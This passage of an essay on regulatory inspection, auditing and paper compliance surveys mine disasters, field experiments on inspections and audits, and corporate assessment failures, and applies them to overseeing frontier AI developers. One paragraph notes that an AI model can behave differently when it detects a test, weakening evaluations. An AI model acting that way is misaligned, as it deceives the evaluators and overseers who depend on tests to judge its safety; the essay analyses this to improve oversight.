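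MSHA concluded in its accident investigation that basic safety measures would have prevented the deaths. The coal-cutting machine had worn bits and was missing seven water sprays, and it probably ignited methane that had built up because of poor ventilation. A small methane explosion then set off coal dust, which the company had let accumulate for months. The company had also spread far too little rock dust, the crushed stone that stops coal dust from burning.

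Much of this was visible, and the company, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, worked hard to keep inspectors from seeing it. When inspectors arrived at the gate, surface staff warned the miners below, who could fix or hide hazards before the inspectors got there. Managers also changed the ventilation in areas the inspectors planned to visit. Giving such warnings is illegal, and a federal court later convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about the practice.

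The company also kept two sets of books. The law required an examination book listing every hazard, open to miners and inspectors. A second, internal set recorded production and maintenance, and it included hazards missing from the official book, such as the practice of removing water sprays from the cutting machine. The company reported only half of the mine's accidents in 2009.

Miners could have told inspectors what was going on, and MSHA ran a free hotline for anonymous complaints. But managers threatened people who stopped production for safety reasons, and one company official suspended a foreman for a delay of an hour or two. In the roughly four years before the explosion, MSHA received no complaints about conditions underground.

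### What the inspectors missed on their own

The company's deception doesn't fully explain the inspectors' failures. The official examination books listed hazards that the company had left uncorrected and showed that it had skipped required checks. The U.S. Department of Labor lists among the inspectors' failings that they made poor use of these books when judging how negligent the company had been. They also overlooked significant deficiencies in the company's ventilation and roof control plans.

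An internal review by MSHA (2012) covered the 18 months before the explosion. Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB* reports that inspectors failed to examine parts of the mine and missed accumulations of coal dust. They also took too few samples to check whether the company had spread enough rock dust, according to the radio station WRTI (2012). MSHA had drawn up recommendations after a large methane leak at the mine in 2004, but its district office didn't keep them on file or pass them on to new managers. The mine's ventilation plan didn't account for the leak.

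The reviewers traced these failings to earlier budget cuts, inexperienced inspectors and turnover among managers. Staff shortages had also led the agency to skip special investigations into the mine's persistent safety problems. So even where the law guarantees frequent visits, an agency short of resources may send inspectors who don't know what to look for, and drop the slower inquiries needed to connect one violation with the next.

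The reviewers concluded that the inspectors' mistakes did not cause the explosion. This conclusion deserves some caution because the reviewers also worked for MSHA, although none had current enforcement duties in the district. The Labor Secretary had an outside group, the UBB Independent Assessment Panel, examine the reviewers' methods and conclusions.

### Numbers, distance, courts and records

A shortage of people can't fully explain why enforcement lapsed after 1802. Two visitors for each place with a mill would have come to dozens across the country, far more than the four inspectors of 1833. Enforcement lapsed because the visitors were unpaid and no superior expected their reports. At OSHA, where enforcement is a paid job, most sites go unchecked because there are too few inspectors.

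Distance mainly helped the people under inspection. Lancashire mill-owners had time to hear that Horner was nearby, and Massey's managers could clean up while inspectors travelled from the mine gate to the coal face. An inspectorate can visit more often, but each visit will be less useful if the company knows about it in advance. US export officers who visit chip buyers abroad may face the same problem.

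Weak courts and low fines were the main reason enforcement became a formality in the mills. In the first Ashworth case the inspector found the breaches, brought charges and won convictions, so the official record looks like successful enforcement. But the fines were only £3 each, which gave the firm no financial reason to stop, and more inspectors would have produced more fines of the same size.

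The main weakness of inspection at Upper Big Branch was that inspectors depended on the company's own records and on what it let them see. In terms of the inspection game, visits were frequent but each had a low chance of finding a breach. Much of what happened there was concealment of violations rather than paper compliance, but the two reinforced each other. The official examination book made it look as if the company was checking for hazards, so an inspector who trusted it had less reason to search for a second book.

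Frontier AI developers are more like the mine than the typical American workplace, because even a small inspectorate could visit them often but would depend heavily on the developers' own records. Information from workers may be one way around this. At the Earby mill, the inspector had already visited and found nothing, and he caught the owners only because a worker was willing to talk. The miners at Upper Big Branch also knew about the missing sprays and the coal dust, but they were afraid of losing their jobs.

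## What do field studies show about inspections and audits?

Workplaces that inspectors visit often have more injuries than workplaces they don't visit, because inspectors tend to go where someone has complained or been hurt. Injury rates also usually fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. A simple comparison could therefore make useless inspections look harmful or helpful. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying inspections assigned at random, because the inspected and uninspected workplaces should then differ beforehand only by luck.

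### Random safety inspections in the United States

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not picked. Each pair came from the same industry and part of the state. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees.

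The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that employers must keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order firms to fill them in, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even when the number of actual injuries hasn't changed. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturers more than doubled.

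After a random inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of compensation claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that there was evidence of a decline lasting at least five years, the longest period the team studied. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the team found no effect on jobs, pay or sales. The sales estimate was imprecise, however, and consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

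Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor did not accept this. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in Cal/OSHA's draw, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms the draw had picked, and some of the skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. The department rated the evidence as moderate.

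A larger study examined random inspections by the federal agency, OSHA. Its Site-Specific Targeting programme covered workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, and for many of them a random draw decided which were inspected in a given year. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, the researchers followed 13,251 workplaces that entered the draw between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces that OSHA picked had 3% fewer injuries involving time off work over the next few years than those it did not pick. The researchers had chosen this as their main outcome in advance, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

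The 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the workplaces OSHA picked were never inspected, while 24% of those it did not pick were inspected within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an actual inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. That is close to the Californian result, but it depends more on how the researchers handled the later visits. Even at the cautious estimate of 0.8 injuries avoided per inspection, inspections look cheap, since each one cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury avoided.

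Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would reduce injuries most. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they explain that OSHA favours workplaces with bad past records, which may not be the most dangerous ones today or the ones most likely to improve.

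None of these figures includes improvements that firms make because they fear an inspection. The studies compare inspected firms with firms that could have been inspected but weren't, so any deterrence that affects both groups equally cancels out.

### Certain audits of village roads

In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken set out to measure the fear of an audit. In 2003 a national programme was paying villages to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. The government's audit agency checked about 4% of the projects.

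In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) raised the chance of an audit to 100% for some of the 608 villages in the study, chosen by randomly selecting subdistricts. Officials in those villages learned before construction started that auditors would come and read out their findings at a public village meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much material was in it. Other staff asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand and gravel always gets lost, so the team also built four short test roads, where nobody stole anything, to see how much would seem to be missing.

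In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of the money for the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken used several methods to calculate the difference and settled on a fall of about eight percentage points, although one method gave only 4.8 points for the roads alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

The improvement seems to have come from the expectation of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit.

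Even when villages were certain to be audited, nearly a fifth of the money still went missing. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, mostly breaches of procedure. Half the villages had not kept the daily spending ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked enough receipts. These findings could embarrass an official but seldom proved theft, and prosecutions were rare. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money went missing in those villages, which suggests that audits are more effective when voters can punish officials for the findings.

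The paperwork had some value as evidence. Villages that scored well on the auditors' administrative checklist had less money missing, but scores for the physical condition of the road were not linked to missing money.

Villages hid theft by exaggerating quantities, which are hard to verify once a road is built. They reported honest prices, which an auditor can compare with a supplier's. In villages expecting an audit, project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not examine. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another.

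Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Handing out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on total losses. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters. Insider tips, which helped Leonard Horner catch mill-owners, may likewise depend on a channel that the people under inspection don't control.

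### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The auditors in Olken's study worked for the government. In many industries, though, the audited company hires and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement in Gujarat, India.

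From 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had to send the state regulator an audit every year. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

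The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work plus a small profit.
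3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks were unannounced, and the staff measured the same pollutants at the same spots.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

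The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to see how honestly they normally reported. The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot from a plant's boiler, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
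|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks didn't. Honest readings could cluster there if plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if officials set the limit where most plants could meet it, but then the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. Under the old system, 59% of back-checks were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who were only covering for polluters had no reason to hide clean results, so some were probably writing down a number under the limit without measuring anything.

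Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the experiment.

### What happened to the pollution

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

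The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were far above the limit. One common measure of water pollution has a limit of 30 milligrams per litre, but it averaged 191 in back-checks of plants whose waste water got no further treatment. If it fell by the average percentage for water pollutants, it would still be about 130. A regulator that counted only passes and fails would have missed most of the benefit.

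The dirtiest plants responded because they had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases when readings were up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit. The size of the average fall in pollution depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of values, the effect dropped to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

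The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Higher pay is unlikely to have been enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who started doing the work properly would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the new fee was only 21,000 above the old average. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately even at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

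The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that results could fade if the back-checkers started colluding with the auditors. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a given year, a problem the new system did not fix.

### When more inspections did little

At the same time, the researchers ran a second experiment with the same regulator, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They left the private auditors alone and doubled the rate of visits by the regulator's own inspectors for a randomly chosen group of plants, requiring the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments. Compliance rose only slightly.

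The regulator had already been focusing its visits on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Duflo and colleagues used these patterns to model how the regulator and the plants behave. In the model, visits the regulator chose led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random visits. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as a normal one, because random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters whom the regulator punished.

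Differences in targeting may explain why this seems to conflict with the American results, where random inspections reduced injuries. The American agencies chose at random only from dangerous industries or from workplaces with very high injury rates, so they had done much of the targeting beforehand. In Gujarat, the extra visits often went to plants that the regulator had good reason to leave alone.

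The result doesn't justify relying on a regulator's instincts alone, because Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A purely random schedule is also easier to defend where a regulator might be corrupt or where, as in the inspection game, companies would exploit a predictable pattern. A lottery that gives riskier sites a higher chance of a visit would keep some of the advantages of both targeting and randomness.

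### Pollution on days when nobody measures

Predictable checks are a particular problem when a company can behave well only on the day of a check. Under the US Clean Air Act, some official air monitors run every day, but others run every three, six or twelve days on a schedule anyone can know in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the days in between, to study pollution in places with a six-day schedule.

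The air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments took part as well as polluters. Local governments had a motive because breaking the standard can bring costly requirements for local factories.

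The average gap was small, about 1.6%, according to the blog Law in Action. But satellites measure the air over a whole area, including pollution from sources that didn't adjust when they polluted, so the plants that did may have cut their pollution by much more. The American Economic Association notes that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

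In 2025 the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, was still examining whether predictable monitoring led to under-reported pollution. Officials may also turn a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a way to detect this by testing whether monitors tend to shut down when local governments expect the air to get worse. Missing data can be a warning sign, and an inspector who looks only at the recorded values won't see it.

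### Automatic monitors in China

China's central government had a related problem, because it judged local officials partly on pollution data that they could influence. It then automated the monitors, on different dates in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from just before and after each switch. Automating a monitor would not change the air itself, so a sudden change in the readings would point to earlier errors or manipulation.

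Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the air didn't change, the old readings were on average about 26% too low. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that the false readings had kept some people from protecting themselves.

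Automatic monitors still need operators, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies the companies that run China's monitoring stations. The companies don't work in their home cities, and their assignments show no link with a city's economy or pollution. This random assignment keeps a city from choosing its operator, but the city can still award that company other contracts afterwards. The paper found a clear drop in air pollution around the time such contracts were signed. Duflo and colleagues similarly argued that in Gujarat, random assignment without back-checks would have left room for side payments.

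### What the studies support together

Each of these studies used a measurement that the people under inspection didn't control. Olken took core samples from the roads, Zou used satellite data, and the Gujarat team used engineers from outside the audit market. Without those engineers' measurements, the Gujarat plants would have looked 93% compliant on particulate matter.

The evidence on auditors' incentives is strong but narrow. The Gujarat experiment showed that a change in the rules changed pollution, which few studies of auditing do. However, it tested one package of reforms in one state over two years, and the package worked partly because the regulator was willing to shut down the worst plants.

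Surprise matters most when those being inspected can stop breaking the rules for a day, as the cities in Zou's study and the mine managers at Upper Big Branch could. Olken's villages knew for certain that auditors were coming, but the audits still worked because a road built with too little gravel still had too little when the auditors arrived. Inspectors can therefore announce a check in advance if it examines lasting physical evidence or records that nobody can alter.

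More inspections helped in American workplaces but did little in Gujarat. Many workplace hazards are easy to see, and an inspector can order the employer to fix them. In Gujarat, the extra inspections mostly went to plants that faced little risk of serious punishment. The number of inspections alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a regime works, even if the inspectors' reports are accurate.

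### Does AI have anything to measure?

These lessons apply to AI only where it resembles a polluting plant in certain ways. A back-check requires a quantity that both sides agree on and that a second person can remeasure. Some claims by AI companies and compute users meet this requirement much better than others.

| Claim | Agreed quantity? | Can someone repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre holds a certain number of chips | Yes | Yes, by counting again |
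| A training run used less than 10^26 operations | Yes | Only with access to the company's records or hardware |
| A safety filter covers all of a model's traffic | Yes | Yes, with test accounts and complete logs |
| A model can't help a novice make a weapon | Only a test score, with no agreed pass mark | Yes for the same test, but another test may give a different answer |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | No | No, a second expert can only offer another judgement |

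The field studies are a reasonable guide for the first three claims. For example, a random sample of traffic from all of Anthropic's platforms could have revealed the contractor lapse.

A second evaluator can repeat a test of what an AI model can do on exactly the same model, which is impossible with a river or a chimney. But the score depends partly on how hard the evaluator tries, which tools the model gets and how the questions are worded. Two evaluators could get the same reassuring score because they both used the same weak test.

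The Gujarat bonus would be hardest to copy for overall judgements of risk. It worked because the back-check gave a good estimate of the true pollution level. If a regulator paid two risk assessors for agreeing with each other, each would have a reason to guess what the other would write. Disagreement between them would still be useful as a sign that the company's risk rating was less certain than it looked, but it wouldn't show who was right.

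False reports would also be harder to detect among a small number of AI developers. In Gujarat, the researchers had readings from hundreds of plants, so a cluster of false readings just below the pollution limit stood out. If a few frontier developers each declared a training run slightly under a legal threshold, that could easily be a coincidence. Randomly assigning assessors is also harder when they need months to learn how one company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues expected this difficulty in complex fields such as financial auditing, and suggested that assignments there might need to last longer than a year.

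Zou's result has a counterpart in AI, where a model can behave differently when it detects a test. A city has to know the monitoring schedule to clean up for the day, but the model needs no warning, so a surprise visit to the developer's offices won't solve the problem. The closest equivalent to Zou's satellites would be a comparison of the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, but the developer owns most of the records of ordinary use.

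## Why do companies and inspectors settle for documents?

The regulator in Gujarat knew that its auditors' reports were unreliable, but it kept collecting them. Sociologists have studied arrangements like this since the 1970s, and most of their explanations don't require anyone to lie.

### Structures that earn trust

Researchers kept finding that people's daily work didn't follow company policies and procedures. To explain this, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures, such as departments and policies, because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety department looks responsible to customers, courts and investors, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

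The formal structure that outsiders expect of an organisation often gets in the way of its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and cost money to follow. But the organisation loses support if it openly drops the rules, and it creates a public record of its own failures if it checks closely whether staff follow them. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid both problems by "decoupling", which means keeping the structure, letting staff work as they see fit and avoiding comparison of the two. In their example, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

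They did not regard this as fraud. People in such organisations assume that their colleagues are competent and honest, and often work hard behind the scenes to get good results. An inspection challenges that assumption, so managers try to keep inspections rare and ceremonial. Accrediting bodies and government agencies also tend to accept credentials at face value, because that is more predictable than trying to control the work.

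The paper proposes a theory without testing it, but the theory predicts where decoupling should be common. A company has to keep its structure and its work aligned when buyers can easily judge its product, but it depends more on appearing to be run properly when results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan put research and development units in the second group. Customers of an AI developer can quickly tell whether a model writes working code, but not whether the risk of a catastrophe is very low. By this reasoning, the developer's safety procedures are more likely than its product testing to stop matching daily work.

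### How a procedure becomes proof

Employment law shows how outsiders come to accept a procedure as evidence of compliance. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. As these spread, lawyers and judges began to treat having them as compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations subject to a law end up shaping what it means.

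*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of a procedure that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power, and when the ruling depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motives.

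Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to study which side won the lawsuits. In one case, an employee alleged that her immediate supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told victims to complain first to their immediate supervisor and gave them no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still counted the policy in the employer's favour, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

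On average, judges in the study gave no real scrutiny to about half of the procedures they relied on or examined. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way, though this may be partly because a judge who already favours the employer has a reason to cite its procedures. Some courts did look closely. In a 1986 case, a power company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men and that the promotion wouldn't have broken it anyway.

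### Checking the checks

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a similar shift among auditors in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors of large organisations can't examine every transaction, so they examine the internal controls that are supposed to catch errors. This makes sense as long as they also test whether the controls work. But the easiest evidence to get about a control is the paperwork it generates, so auditors can end up checking records and seeing little of the activity itself. Organisations then arrange their work to leave records that an auditor can follow. Power was interpreting a trend, mostly from British examples, and didn't measure how often audits become a formality.

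A security expert quoted in Gray (2018), *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, used password rules to explain the difference between an assessment and an audit. An assessor confirms that the company has a written policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to create an account with a weak password to see whether the system refuses it. Testing the system takes longer and may produce an unwelcome result.

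### What inspectors gain from a complete file

An inspectorate can count the visits it made last year, but not the accidents it prevented. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson expected agencies to manage by procedure when their managers can see what staff do but not what results from it. An inspector who has to complete 50 visits a year has good reason not to spend three months on one puzzling case.

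Inspectors also settle for documents because they usually know less about the technology than the company does. An inspector who can't judge whether a test was hard enough can still see that the test report has no signature. Such inspectors will tend to find faults in the paperwork, much as Olken's auditors in Indonesia found missing ledgers and receipts more readily than theft.

The company's specialists and lawyers will contest a serious finding, and the inspector's superiors may not want the dispute, as Leonard Horner learned from the Home Secretary. A missing signature is easy to prove and easy to fix, so neither side has much reason to argue about it. A complete file also protects inspectors if a disaster follows, by showing that they followed the procedure. Auditors have one more reason to be satisfied with the file when the company pays them.

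### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. When someone installed an app, Facebook also gave the app's developer data about that person's friends, even those who had chosen to share their information only with friends. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said auditors would make sure companies under such orders kept their privacy promises.

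Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor. The order required the assessor to certify that Facebook's privacy controls had given "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information throughout the two years. PwC (2015) said it used inquiry, observation and inspection. But Facebook had decided what PwC would inspect. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined its programme.

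Gray points out that Facebook and Google both chose attestation audits, which start from management's own claims about its controls. Another expert she quotes compared getting a security certificate to a high jump in which the company designs the bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it. The order required Facebook's assessor, PwC, to explain why the controls suited the company's size and complexity. PwC largely repeated the order's wording and added that Facebook's management had developed the criteria. California's AI law has a similar weakness, because developers write the safety frameworks that the law holds them to.

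PwC gave Facebook a favourable verdict three times, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that, in the meantime, Facebook generally didn't vet third-party app developers before giving them data. Its platform had more than 36 million third-party apps in 2012. According to the complaint, developers had to tick a box agreeing to Facebook's rules, and an automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review the policy itself.

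Facebook relied instead on punishing developers who broke the rules. The complaint alleges that Facebook was more lenient with developers who were worth more to it financially, and that it never told its assessor this. It also alleges that Facebook let more than two dozen developers keep collecting data about users' friends after announcing that this had stopped, in some cases until 2018. Facebook settled for $5 billion, so no court tested these claims at trial.

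PwC's third assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017. Facebook knew by December 2015 that a researcher had improperly sold data on tens of millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the SEC (2019), the US financial markets regulator. The assessment still found that Facebook's controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness", according to the privacy group EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy. That copy doesn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale.

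The assessments failed mainly at the third of the six stages from rule to changed conduct. PwC tested the controls Facebook had chosen, which was unlikely to reveal a practice that Facebook hadn't mentioned. Testers could have registered an app, broken a rule and watched what happened, although even that might not have shown the favouritism towards valuable developers.

The assessments did find one problem. In 2013 PwC reported "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether phone makers followed its data rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). The FTC received the warning, but the public learned of it only five years later, from a letter to a US senator. The inspection worked as far as the fourth stage, but no penalty or order followed at the time.

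FTC staff did read the assessments. In 2015 they spotted a possible gap in coverage and asked how far PwC had examined the companies that Facebook had bought. PwC answered in a letter to Facebook, "our client", explaining that affiliates operating independently were outside the scope of the order. When staff asked again in 2017, PwC sent Facebook another letter, which said that Facebook's own account matched the assessment.

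The 2019 settlement with the FTC newly required the assessor to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and not to rely mainly on what management said. The first assessor to work this way, the consulting firm Protiviti (2021), reported gaps and weaknesses in the programme. Facebook was under much closer scrutiny by then, so the new rules may not be the only reason for these findings. But its privacy controls are unlikely to have become worse than in the years when PwC approved them.

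### The Nimrod safety case

The Ministry of Defence accepted the Nimrod aircraft's safety case while the risk that proved fatal, fuel leaking onto a hot pipe, was still unresolved. That danger had been in the design for decades, and Haddon-Cave's 2009 review blamed three organisations for missing it.

At the handover meeting in 2004, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's project team accepted the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ, a defence technology company hired as the independent adviser, also approved the work without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption resembles the confidence Meyer and Rowan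 describe, and it makes a safety case look like a formality.

The Nimrod regime broke down at the second stage. It had a reviewer and a signature, but the reviewers didn't really look. The reports listed the open hazards, so a careful reader could have found the problem without special powers or tests. Facebook's assessor, by contrast, could have read every page it received and still not learned how the company punished app developers. BAE's concealment at the Nimrod meeting succeeded because the other two parties wanted to finish the task.

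### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Delegation gives the agency access to expertise it couldn't afford, and air travel became much safer over the decades the FAA relied on delegation.

In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as meeting its safety standards. New software on the aircraft, called MCAS, could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

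In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. Notes from a 2013 meeting show that Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised employees agreed with the plan to play down MCAS.

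These employees formally worked for the FAA but in practice worked for Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

Certification failed mainly at the fourth stage. People inside the system had found the danger, but their finding never reached the officials who needed it. The fifth stage failed after the first crash. In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

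### When required paperwork changes conduct

None of this proves that paperwork is useless. The cases became famous because they went badly, and safety plans that work don't lead to public inquiries. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's theory, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Researchers in other fields have studied whole groups of firms to find out.

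Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) named the approach of requiring each firm to study its own risks and write a plan to reduce them, rather than telling it which equipment to use or limiting the harm it causes. Food safety rules work this way when they make a processor identify the steps at which contamination could occur. The paper argued that the approach suits industries where firms differ too much for a single technical rule and where the regulator can't easily measure the results. Both are true of frontier AI. But Coglianese and Lazer also warned that regulators still have to check that firms plan seriously and carry out the plans, which is hardest in these same industries.

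Lori Bennear tested such rules in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted them to cut releases of toxic chemicals. She compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, about 31,000 in total. Plants that had to plan cut their releases by roughly 30% more, although the effect seems to have faded after about six years. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. The study's main weakness is that plants estimate and report their own releases, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting.

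A firm may also give real power to the people it hires to satisfy a regulator. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. Many had a say in product design and company strategy. The officers partly credited the FTC, whose broad and changing idea of unfair conduct meant that no fixed checklist could keep a company safe. The sample was far from random, the officers were describing their own influence, and the FTC also oversaw Facebook. But the interviews suggest that firms may do more than paperwork when they are unsure what a regulator will accept. Edelman's cases lacked that uncertainty because judges told employers that having a policy was enough.

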